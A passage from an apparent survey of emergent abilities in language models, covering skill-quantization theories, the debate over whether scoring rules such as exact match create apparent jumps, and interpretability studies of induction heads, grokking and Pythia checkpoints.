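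The theory also does not predict jumps. Competence at a skill is a fraction that rises gradually, and Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence". *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) derives abrupt changes from a similar starting point. It treats skills as points in a network and links two skills when the model can combine them. As links accumulate, most skills suddenly join into one large cluster, and a task whose skills all lie in that cluster becomes solvable. If a task mixes skills of several levels, its performance curve averages several of these abrupt rises and looks smoother.

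### What later experiments confirmed and disputed

Work in 2025 and 2026 supports the claim that a smooth average can hide abrupt changes. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) reports on a network trained on 64 even-or-odd tasks that were equally difficult but appeared at different frequencies. The loss on each task collapsed at a different time, and the fall in total loss was 22.6 times as broad as the median task's. For natural language, the paper cites Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026), who split a model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had obscured.

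The all-or-nothing assumption has less support. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models gradually built up internal features before suddenly mastering a whole task, so a sudden change in the score did not mean a sudden change inside the network. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes a rival theory in which networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. Under some conditions, this theory produces the same exponents as the quantization model, so a good fit to the loss curve can't determine which theory is right.

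A single ordered list of skills is also too simple. Minniti and colleagues rank a skill by its frequency divided by its difficulty, which depends on what the network already knows. For example, a network learns to compute x⁸ more easily if it can already square numbers. They tested this with pairs of tasks in which one computation builds on the other. When the two appeared about equally often, the network learned the simpler one first. When the composite task appeared five times as often, the network learned most of the composites first, apparently by a direct shortcut. The mixture of training data can therefore change which skills a network learns as well as when it learns them. They have not yet tested the theory on natural language.

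Chance also affects the order in which networks learn. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a problem whose parts were equally frequent and equally complex. Networks that started from different seeds learned the parts in different orders. The quantization model provides no way to rank such parts.

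Models learn a broader range of tasks in a fairly stable order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed 91 simple tasks through the training of models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. The models learned copying first, then simple operations on words, and multi-step arithmetic late. The rank correlation between two models' orders, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs when "learned" meant passing a fixed accuracy. The agreement was substantially lower when each model was measured against its own best score. These tasks probably differ enough in difficulty that their order stays the same when the data and seed change, while tasks of nearly equal difficulty can swap places.

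The same experiment bears on Arora and Goyal's theory, because 38 of the tasks were chains of simpler ones, such as translating a word and then reversing its letters. In 54 of 76 comparisons, the combined task was not learned before either component. In 19 it was learned before one component, and in three before both. Scores on chains that included reversing a word usually stayed at zero throughout training. These results do not refute the theory, which predicts competence on most combinations in text like the training text but allows exceptions. They do show that the theory implies little about any particular combination.

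*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the quantization model to build a joint scaling law for model size and the amount of distinct text. Training on the same text again gives a model no examples of new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model should depend on how much distinct text is available. The theory can forecast loss in this way without identifying individual skills.

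### Why neither theory names the next skill

In the quantization model, a developer can infer from the total loss how many skills a network has, but would need the list of skills to know which one comes next. Michaud and colleagues suggested that a developer could forecast an ability by estimating how often the skill would help predict the training text. With a at 0.083, overestimating that frequency tenfold would lead the developer to expect the skill in a network about eight times too small, which might still be a useful warning.

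Nobody has a reliable way to make the estimate for a skill that no model has yet. The grouping method starts from tokens that a trained model already predicts well, so it can find a skill only after some model has learned it. Counting examples of the skill in the text isn't enough either, because a corpus with few written sums may have many prices, dates and sports results that a model could predict better if it could add. If Minniti and colleagues are right about difficulty, the developer would also need to know which earlier skills the new one builds on.

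Arora and Goyal's proof holds for any set of mistakes, wherever they fall, so it doesn't need an analysis of training. For the same reason, it can guarantee that most skills work without showing which ones. Arora and Goyal add that they can't predict how quickly the loss will fall within a particular area, such as mathematics or computer code, even when the total loss is known.

The stable order that Liu and colleagues found comes closer to a forecast, since a developer could check which of the 91 tasks usually follows the ones a model has just learned. But the order covers only tasks that earlier models have already been tested on. Liu and colleagues also predicted the learning curves of held-out combined tasks, using the other tasks' scores at the same points in training and the model's internal activity on questions it had answered correctly. Their predictions explained between 68 and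 84 per cent of the variation. Because the method needs these measurements, it can fill in a missing curve only for a model that has already been trained.

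## How the choice of score can turn steady improvement into a jump

Michaud and colleagues attributed abrupt abilities to the skills a network learns. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), the Stanford paper that the House Science Committee treated as a debunking, attributes them to how researchers score answers. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a model can get steadily better at producing each token of an answer while its score stays at zero, because the scoring rule gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. The score then jumps when the model starts getting whole answers right, even though the model itself has not changed suddenly.

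### From the loss on one token to the mark for an answer

Take a family of models that differ in their number of parameters, N, and suppose that the loss on each token of an answer falls as a power law:

loss(N) = (N / c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative. Since the loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, the probability of the right token is

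p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

which rises smoothly towards 1 as the models grow. Now suppose that the right answer has L tokens and that researchers use exact match, a rule that gives 1 if every token is right and 0 otherwise. If the model's chance of getting one token right doesn't depend on the others, then

exact match(N) = p(N)^L = exp(−L × loss(N))

| Probability of each token | 1 token | 5 tokens | 50 tokens |
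|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 3.1% | less than 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| 0.9 | 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 95% | 61% |

Raising the per-token accuracy p from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 9 points to the exact-match score on one-token answers and 60 points on 50-token answers. Token edit distance instead gives partial credit by counting the tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. For an answer of L tokens, this is roughly L × (1 − p), so for a 50-token answer it falls from 25 to 5 to 0.5 as p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99.

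To see the effect of scale, suppose that the loss per token halves with every tenfold increase in model size. These figures are invented.

| Model size (smallest = 1) | Loss per token | Probability of each token | Exact match, 5 tokens | Wrong tokens out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
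| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

A researcher who trained only models of sizes 1, 10 and 10,000 would see scores of 0, 2 and 61 per cent and probably report a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues list testing too few large models as one of three causes of apparent jumps, alongside the scoring rule and small test sets.

They acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. For a single problem, multiplying the token probabilities is still exact if each p is the probability of that token given the correct tokens before it. The error comes from using one average p for every token and every problem. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.99 on half the problems and 0.5 on the other half, it will get 49 per cent of five-token answers right, while the formula with the average probability of 0.745 gives 23 per cent. The formula is therefore a guide to the curve's shape, but not its exact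 height.

### Multiple choice and small tests

Multiple-choice grading can also turn steady improvement into a jump, even when the answer is a single letter. Under the usual rule, a model scores 1 if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other, and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a question has two options, and three models of increasing size give the correct one probabilities of 0.40, 0.49 and 0.51. They score 0, 0 and 1, although the probability rose much less between the second and third models than between the first and second. The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 article on checking weather forecasts, measures the squared gap between the stated probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. With two options, it is the square of 1 minus the probability of the correct one. The three models would score 0.36, 0.26 and 0.24.

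*From Approximation to Emergence* gives a general model in which each answer has a hidden continuous score Z. Z may rise steadily with the logarithm of scale, but the benchmark reports only the probability that Z is above some threshold. How abrupt the rise in the benchmark looks must depend on how much Z varies between questions. If every question were equally hard, a family of models would cross the threshold on all of them at about the same size, and the benchmark would jump. MMLU's questions range from high school to professional level, so models ought to cross at many different sizes and the average ought to climb gradually. Grading only the model's top choice can't make such a varied test jump unless something also causes models to cross the threshold on many questions at about the same size.

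A test of 100 questions can't register a score between 0 and 1 per cent. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.9 will get about 0.5 per cent of 50-token answers exactly right, so it has about a 60 per cent chance of getting none right on such a test. Researchers who see the zero may conclude that the model can't do the task at all. Exact match makes this problem worse because it lowers small models' true scores so far that only a very large test can distinguish them from zero.

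### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the idea on the GPT-3 family, whose best-known jumps were in arithmetic. They used the four models that OpenAI was then selling access to, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They gave each model two solved examples and asked it to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers.

With exact match, scores on four- or five-digit answers stayed near zero and then jumped as models grew. When the team rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved gradually with size, and each extra digit worsened the score by a roughly constant amount, as expected from the formula for edit distance. When the team returned to exact match with more test problems, all four models, including the smallest, scored above chance. Accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with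 each extra digit, as expected from p^L.

This is good evidence that the small models had some of the ability despite scoring zero. It is weaker evidence that the ability grows smoothly with scale, since the largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and it is easy to fit a smooth curve to only four points.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate loss from the scores that OpenAI published in 2020 for three-digit addition. The loss on a whole answer, summed over its tokens, should be about minus the logarithm of the exact-match score. That gives 4.9 at 2.7 billion parameters, 4.7 at 6.7 billion, 2.5 at 13 billion and 0.2 at 175 billion. These estimates are rough because exact match is based on the answers a model printed, not the probability it gave to the right one. But the sharp drop in loss after 6.7 billion is too big to be noise, since the scores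 at 6.7 and 13 billion correspond to 18 and 168 correct answers out of 2,000.

Between 13 and 175 billion parameters, the estimated loss on addition fell elevenfold. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a law to average loss in which each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. Under that law, an elevenfold fall would take more than 45 doublings, and these two GPT-3 models are fewer than four doublings apart. Schaeffer and colleagues say they use the power law only as an illustration, and their argument needs just a smooth fall in the loss on the task's own tokens. For addition, though, that fall must have been far steeper than the fall in average loss. Exact match can explain why the small models' progress was hard to see, but not why the loss on sums started to drop so fast when it did.

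### Jumps by metric in BIG-bench

Other developers kept their models private in 2023, so researchers had to study them through published results. Jumps should appear under any reasonable score if they come from the abilities themselves, but mostly under a few scoring rules if those rules cause them.

The team calculated the breakthroughness of the published BIG-bench curves, which it called the "emergence score", and found possible jumps under at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics for the benchmark's tasks. It also used a list of jumps marked by hand by Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper on emergent abilities. Those jumps occurred under only 4 metrics, and more than 92 per cent of them were under multiple-choice grade or exact match. In an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Schaeffer called metrics of this kind "very harsh judges". The article describes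 the preprint, so it gives different totals, with jumps under 4 of 29 metrics.

If most BIG-bench curves use those two metrics, most jumps would appear under them even if the choice of metric had no effect, and the 92 per cent figure would prove little. A better test keeps the task and the model the same and changes only the metric. The team could do this for Google's LaMDA models because BIG-bench had made their outputs public. They picked tasks on which LaMDA's score jumped under multiple-choice grading and plotted the Brier score instead, and the jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues count only three such tasks, because a fourth, on Swahili proverbs, had shown no jump under the original metric either.

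Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that anyone who looks through enough combinations of task, metric and model family will find some that jump by chance. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics and 10 model families. They put the number of combinations at around a million, though multiplying their own figures gives about 88,000, which is still enough for the warning to hold.

### Making vision models jump

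"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" shows that the choice of score can produce a jump in image models, where the team knew of no earlier reports of abrupt abilities. The team trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted a photograph as reconstructed only if its squared error was below a fixed cut-off, the score stayed flat and then rose sharply for certain cut-offs.

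They did the same with networks that classify handwritten characters and digits. Accuracy on single images rose steadily with network size. When they gave credit only if the network classified every image in a set correctly, the ability seemed to appear suddenly with larger sets, especially when they plotted only a few network sizes.

These experiments establish that a scoring rule is enough to create a jump, but they can't establish that the published jumps in language models came about this way, and the team doesn't claim that they did. In the paper's limitations, the team says that language models may well have emergent abilities and that its point concerns only some of those reported.

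### A threshold that survives continuous scores

The most direct challenge comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), by a team from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI. The team found a threshold at a training loss of about 2.2 on four of its twelve tests: MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Of the more than 30 models that the team trained, the 28 with at most 6 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens stayed close to chance on all four tests.

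The team then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. With both measures, the trend in scores still changed at the same loss.

The Brier score had also been improving before that point, but this does not necessarily support Schaeffer and colleagues, because a model can improve its Brier score without using the question. MMLU questions have four options, each correct equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on the first option has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75. Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as the chance level and count only improvements below it. They applied the same reasoning to the LaMDA curves and concluded that only the largest model beat chance on the four tasks, although they had to guess how Schaeffer's team had scaled the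 scores.

They raise a similar objection to Xia's study of Meta's OPT models, in which the perplexity of the correct option improved smoothly. The wrong options also became more probable, and the correct option separated from them only late in training. A continuous score on the correct answer can improve for a long time without the model getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues came to accept much the same point, that probability also shifts among the wrong options as models grow, which makes multiple-choice scores hard to predict.

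One possible reply to Du is that MMLU tests both choosing an answer and matching it to a letter. *OLMES* (2024), a standard for evaluating language models, distinguishes the lettered format, in which the model must name A, B, C or D, from the cloze format, in which the tester inserts the text of each option into the prompt and compares the probabilities. A model that has only learned to continue text is unlikely to answer with a letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) splits the lettered task into the same two steps, and Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found signs of both inside models. They could read off the position of the winning option as soon as the model had processed the last option, but could read off its letter only shortly before the model answered.

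*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on a family of open models, notes that smaller models need the cloze format while larger ones can answer with letters. So a small model might favour the right answer and still score at chance because it can't match that answer to its letter. Some of the turn at a loss of 2.2 could therefore come from models learning the lettered format. Nobody seems to have checked this on Du's models, and one of the team's results counts against it. RACE, a reading test, also has lettered options and came with solved examples in a similar format, but its scores rose steadily from the start. Du and colleagues think that MMLU is harder. Rescoring the same checkpoints on MMLU in cloze format would do much to settle the question.

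Du and colleagues tried continuous scores only on MMLU and C-Eval. GSM8K problems take several steps and earn a mark only for the right final answer, which is where the p^L effect should be strong, so the threshold on that test could still come from the scoring. Du and colleagues also describe the threshold more mildly than the survey does, writing that performance "gradually climbs" once the loss is below 2.2. They found a bend in the curve rather than a leap, though a forecast that extends the flat part would still be wrong.

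### Jumps under partial credit

Some jumps fall outside the 92 per cent, and neither exact match nor multiple-choice grading can account for them. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, which replies to the Stanford paper among others, Wei gives the example of a BIG-bench task in which models transcribe text into the International Phonetic Alphabet. The loss on this task has a large kink, even though loss is a continuous score. Wei also plotted several BIG-bench scores that give partial credit and found that they rose sharply at the same model size. Berti and colleagues report jumps under partial credit on modified arithmetic, questions about the periodic table and French–English translation.

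Some of these cases are weaker evidence than they look, because a score that gives partial credit can still penalize small errors heavily. Translations are often scored with BLEU, which checks how many runs of one, two, three and four words a translation shares with a reference. It multiplies the four results, so a translation with no matching four-word run can score zero. In an appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a three-word output that matches its reference perfectly but scores zero because it has no four-word run. In their simulations, BLEU fell steeply when the error rate per token rose slightly. A jump in BLEU on French–English translation is therefore poor evidence against their argument.

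The choice of score doesn't explain the kink in phonetic transcription, which appears in the loss. Nor does it explain the results of a 2025 study by Gu and colleagues, which Berti and colleagues describe. Gu's team mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text and found sharp transitions in how well models learned the biographies, both as the models grew and as the share of biographies increased. These transitions appeared in the loss on held-out text. Zhao and colleagues still found two separate clusters of runs after they replaced exact match with a continuous score, the largest loss on any one token.

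Schaeffer and colleagues allow for such cases. They mention an alternative explanation, in which the power law for loss itself has breaks, and say that each explanation could be true of different abilities.

### Whether the rescored curves are smooth

Berti and colleagues also dispute the central graphs, pointing out that several edit-distance curves are irregular, including those for multiplication with one-, three- and four-digit answers and for addition with four- and five-digit answers. The Stanford paper calls the curves' match with its formula "qualitative" and gives no measure of the fit.

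Berti and colleagues also object to the logarithmic accuracy axis in the graph that shows the small models above chance, because it makes a rise from 10 to 100 per cent look no bigger than a rise from 1 to 10. On long answers, accuracy went from under 10 per cent for the smaller models to nearly 100 per cent for the largest, which they still consider a jump regardless of the axis.

Critics of the logarithmic axis are right that the jump in accuracy is still there. But a logarithmic axis for scores is the right one for checking whether they shrink by a constant factor with each extra digit, and only on such an axis could readers tell 0.1 per cent from zero. The graph is evidence against the claim that the small models lacked the ability altogether. It does not justify the word "evaporate", which Schaeffer and colleagues used in their captions to describe the jumps. Wei faced the opposite complaint,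 that emergence is an illusion created by plotting model size on a logarithmic axis. He redrew one of his graphs with a linear axis, and the spike was still visible.

Their last complaint is about edit distance. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 is off by 7,000 but needs only one digit corrected. Edit distance doesn't measure how good an answer is, but this argument only requires it to register small changes in a model's output, which it does. The example does show that edit distance might improve for reasons other than better addition, such as the model learning how many digits an answer should have.

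### Tasks that are all-or-nothing in themselves

Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right about the curves, the all-or-nothing score may be the one people care about. In Wei's example, a user asks for 15 + 23 and wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591 but no more useful, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary.

*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Windows on Theory, compares such jumps in ability to hurdling. An athlete may jump a little higher every week, while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. The post agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues that the underlying improvement is smooth, but points out that many real tasks have a threshold like the hurdle. In multi-step reasoning, for example, one wrong step can spoil everything after it.

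Suppose a computer program has 50 lines and any wrong line breaks it. If a model gets each line right 95 per cent of the time, 8 per cent of its programs will work. At 99 per cent per line, 61 per cent will work, and at 99.9 per cent, 95 per cent will. Counting correct lines instead of working programs would show gradual improvement, but the jump in usefulness would still be real, because the user would have gone from a model that rarely wrote a working program to one that usually did.

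This reply works for sums, programs and proofs, where the person using the answer needs all of it to be right, but less well for multiple choice. A model that raises the probability of the right option from 0.49 to 0.51 has hardly become more useful, and its score jumps from 0 to 1 only because of how the question is marked. Many tasks fall somewhere between. A model that can run its program, read the error message and try again doesn't have to get all 50 lines right the first time, so its success rate may climb earlier and more gradually than the calculation suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric depends on what people want, and they knew of no study of whether human judgements of quality have thresholds of this kind.

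### What is left of the three claims

The argument applies most directly to claims that a model's abilities change suddenly. A sudden rise in the score is not evidence of a sudden change in the model when long answers are marked by exact match, when the test is too small, or when the models compared are too widely spaced in size. Anyone who claims a sudden change now has to show it under a continuous score. Some abilities still jump under such a score, including phonetic transcription and, unless the answer format explains the jump, performance on MMLU.

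Using a continuous score only partly solves the problem of unpredictability. If that score improves among small models while exact match stays at zero, forecasters have a trend to extrapolate. They still have to convert the forecast into the score that matters, and the table above suggests how easily they could get this wrong. On a 50-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 0.9 to 0.99 takes a model from almost always failing to succeeding more than half the time. Wei and colleagues had already seen in 2022 that loss on a task could improve while accuracy stayed flat, and Wei says this didn't help them predict the jump. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to predict when a metric will show abrupt improvement, or which metrics will. "So in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable," she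 said. Windows on Theory adds that researchers often don't know how to break a task into simpler, predictable parts until a model has solved it. For a dangerous ability, researchers may not even have a test to rescore.

Schaeffer and colleagues define emergent abilities as sharp and unpredictable changes in a model's outputs, and their experiments examine only outputs. Their results therefore have little bearing on the claim that larger models have something new in kind. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, sets out a stricter standard and treats the dispute over sharpness as separate from whether a model has reorganised itself internally. By that standard, addition could improve smoothly with scale and still come from a new mechanism, and researchers would have to look inside the network to tell whether it did.

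## How an ability forms inside a network during training

Researchers can watch an ability form inside a single network by graphing the scores of its checkpoints against training steps. A graph of scores against model size instead compares separate networks, each at the end of its training.

A jump on the graph of ability against training steps need not appear on the graph of ability against model size, or the reverse. Suppose an ability appears suddenly at step 20,000 in a large model, 80,000 in a medium-sized one and 150,000 in a small one. If every run stops at step 100,000, the graph against size will show the ability missing from the small model, which only needed more training. If all three models gain the ability at step 20,000, the graph against size will be flat, even though the change was sudden in each run. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov,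 2025) compares studying a finished network to anatomy and watching it train to embryology.

### Induction heads

Most large language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads. For every token, a head calculates weights that determine how much information to take from each earlier token. These weights are the head's attention pattern.

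*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes a pair of attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and has now reached "Mrs" again. A head in an earlier layer has already added to each word a record of the word before it, so "Dursley" is marked as having followed "Mrs". A head in a later layer, the induction head, uses this record to find "Dursley" and makes it more probable as the next word. The heads do this even with random tokens, so the network can't simply have memorized common phrases.

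"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training. It measured in-context learning, or how much a model uses the text in front of it, by subtracting the loss on the 500th token of a passage from the loss on the 50th. Early in training the gap was less than 0.15 nats. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, while induction heads were forming, it rose to about 0.4, and it stayed there. At that level, the probability a model gave the right token was typically about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50, up from at most 1.16 times early in training.

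Larger models ended with roughly the same gap as smaller ones, so this sudden change is barely visible on a graph against model size. The exception was single-layer models, which can't form the pair of heads and never gained much in-context learning.

The change left a visible bump in the total training loss. Most new abilities are too narrow to cause one. Some predictions got worse. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, for example, models became better at finishing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times it appeared earlier.

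Two experiments support a causal link between induction heads and in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues altered the attention calculation so that one head could do work that normally takes two, one-layer models gained in-context learning and deeper models gained it sooner. When they switched off the induction heads in small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. They couldn't run the second test on their largest models, for which they had only about 15 checkpoints. They acknowledged that other multi-layer mechanisms might form at the same time and account for part of the gain.

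Later experiments with small networks and artificial tasks support the causal link. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a small transformer whose training can be described by changes in 19 numbers. Three of them make up an induction head, and the loss dropped as it formed. When the researchers let only those three numbers change, the network learned in much the same way, but slightly faster.

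A network may also learn a less accurate method first. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a network had to choose among five labels, two of which appeared in its prompt. It first learned to guess between those two, and then its loss fell suddenly to almost zero as induction heads formed. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes networks that first predicted tokens from how often each had occurred in the sequence, then switched rapidly to predicting them from how often each had followed the current token. Learning the simpler method appeared to delay learning the better one, so a plateau in the loss may mean that the network has found a partial solution.

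### Grokking and the progress beneath a flat curve

In grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022, a network memorizes its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly starts getting them right.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100 per cent. Accuracy on the test pairs stayed low until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), then rose to nearly 100 per cent.

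The network had learned to add by rotation. If each number is a turn around a circle of 113 steps, then 100 plus 20 is one full turn and 7 steps, and 7 is the remainder when 120 is divided by 113. For each possible answer c, the network calculates the cosine of the angle between the combined turn and the turn for c. The cosine is 1, its highest value, when c is correct.

With single steps, however, the cosine for an answer that is off by one is 0.998, almost as high. The network therefore uses five step sizes at once, multiplying every turn by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52, and adds up the cosines. An answer that is off by 8 still gets 0.998 with 14, but it gets −0.99 with 35. Only the right answer gets 1 at all five step sizes. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting the part for any one of the five step sizes damaged performance, while deleting everything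 else improved it.

They then built two measures of progress from the five frequencies. Restricted loss is the loss when the output keeps only those frequencies, and it falls as the rotation method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only those frequencies are removed. A network that has memorized its answers hardly uses these frequencies, so excluded loss rises as the network relies more on rotation.

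| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat and high | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

For about 8,000 epochs, the network was building the general method while the usual curves stayed flat. Weight decay, a training setting that continually shrinks the parameters, favoured rotation because it needs smaller parameters than memorization. The sudden improvement came only in the last phase, when weight decay removed the memorized answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorized answers, which hampers the general method until it is strong enough to compete.

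Grokking is an imperfect model of how language models gain abilities. It did not occur in these networks without weight decay or a similar constraint. With enough training data, the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing disappeared, though training and test loss still fell sharply together. Language models are pretrained on vast amounts of text, and when one gains an ability, it usually gets better at predicting its training text at the same time.

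### Quiet features

*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* comes closer to the conditions of pretraining, because the networks saw each example at most once. The researchers trained small transformers on ten textbook problems, including binary addition, multiplication and searching a graph of linked points. For each of a range of computing budgets, they kept the model and training settings with the lowest loss.

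On six of the ten problems, loss improved little or slowly as the training budget grew, then dropped steeply. For 16-digit binary addition, it stayed roughly constant before falling to nearly zero. A scoring rule can't have caused these drops, because the researchers measured the loss itself. The same pattern appeared when they fixed the model size and varied the data, and within single training runs, so on these tasks the jumps across scale coincide with jumps during training.

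*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a particular quantity from a network's internal activity, while the loss was still flat. In the addition task, one such quantity was the carry, which probes could read for the early digits well before the loss fell. The paper calls these quantities quiet features and suggests that the loss stays flat because the tasks are all-or-nothing.

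In binary addition, for example, a network can learn to work out the carry and still barely reduce its loss until it can combine the carry with the two digits being added. Each digit of the answer is 1 if an odd number of those three are 1. A network that knows only two of them can do little better than guess at random, which gives a loss of about 0.69 per digit.

As Kendiukhov stresses, a successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. The researchers therefore erased the carry from the network's internal activity. On 16-digit addition, this raised the loss from less than a billionth to 0.03, while erasing a random direction had almost no effect. But the loss before the erasure was so low that this network must already have mastered addition. The test therefore shows that a finished network needs the carry, but not that the early, quiet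 version of the feature caused the drop. Using the probes, the researchers also found that many quiet features faded after the drop, but they didn't investigate why.

### The moment an ability appears in Pythia

The main evidence from ordinary language models comes from Baherwani and colleagues, who used the public Pythia models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. Each of the 50 runs has 154 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart, up to step 143,000.

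Baherwani and colleagues tested four simple abilities: copying a string from earlier in the prompt, completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence should receive something. They counted an ability as present if the fully trained model's most probable next token was correct, then searched back through the checkpoints for the first at which this was true.

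Some of the smaller models never learned the copying task, depending on the random seed. This kind of variation also appears in larger experiments. All ten models of each size succeeded at 160 million and 410 million parameters. Successful runs learned the task at very different times. Larger models learned it earlier on average, so a sudden change during training can become a difference between finished models of different sizes.

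The team next asked what had changed between the last checkpoint without the ability and the first one with it. They ran both checkpoints on the same prompt and recorded the attention pattern of every head in the later one. Then they reran the earlier checkpoint, replacing one head's attention pattern at a time with its later pattern and keeping all other parameters unchanged. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct token, then substituted the later patterns of the top 16 heads together.

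The transplant recovered most of the ability. On the copying task, two of the heads had gone from spreading their attention almost evenly to acting as an induction pair, in which one head attends to the previous token and the other to the material to copy. In the sentence about two people, an attention head that had given much of its weight to "John" moved most of it to the correct name, "Mary". The earlier network could therefore already do much of the rest of the task and mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

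This is stronger evidence than seeing two changes happen together, because the team intervened on one and measured the effect on the other. But they chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt they used to measure recovery, which may overstate the recovery. They also left out heads that had only increased their attention to the first token, a common pattern in transformers. And because the two checkpoints were adjacent, the test shows what was missing just before the ability appeared, but not how long the rest had taken to form.

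The change was also less uniform than the graphs of single prompts suggest. Different prompts for the same task crossed over at different steps, so a benchmark that averages many prompts would show a more gradual rise than any one of them. On the copying task in the 410-million-parameter models, two prompts shared on average only 6 of the 26 heads that mattered for either, though this is well above chance.

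### Why some patterns are hard to find

Nobody knows the correct attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues built artificial tasks where the correct pattern is known. In the first task, the network receives a row of S random bits and has to produce a second row. Each new bit depends on whether an odd or even number of s particular bits in the first row are 1. The network has to learn which bits matter during training.

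With rows of 8 bits, a network could learn the task no matter how many bits mattered. With 16, it struggled most when about half the bits mattered. With 32, networks almost always failed to learn it within 10,000 steps unless only one bit or all of them mattered. The number of possible choices helps explain this. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits from 16 and 12,870 ways to choose 8, but 601 million ways to choose 16 from 32. A nearly correct choice lowers the loss very little, so the loss stays flat until the network finds the whole pattern.

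The second task is to learn a simple pattern in a long text. Each cell in a row takes its colour from three neighbouring cells in the row before, according to one of 256 rules that the network must infer from the earlier rows. As the rows grew from 4 cells to 256, the loss curves changed from smooth to abrupt, and with 512 cells no network made progress in 10,000 steps. Changing the number of rules or colours hardly affected the length of the plateau.

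The researchers then nudged the attention weights towards the right cells. This shortened the plateau to about 100 steps regardless of row length, and the network learned the 512-cell version too. So a network can learn the same rule, scored the same way, either gradually or suddenly, depending on how much text it has to search.

Adding attention heads helped in both tasks, probably because more heads can try more patterns at once. That would explain why larger language models learn sooner, but the effect of size depends on how a network is enlarged. On the first task, adding layers made no difference or made things worse, and networks with 8 or 12 layers failed altogether. Baherwani and colleagues caution that their artificial patterns depend on position, whereas an induction head has to find its target by content.

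### How abrupt the changes are

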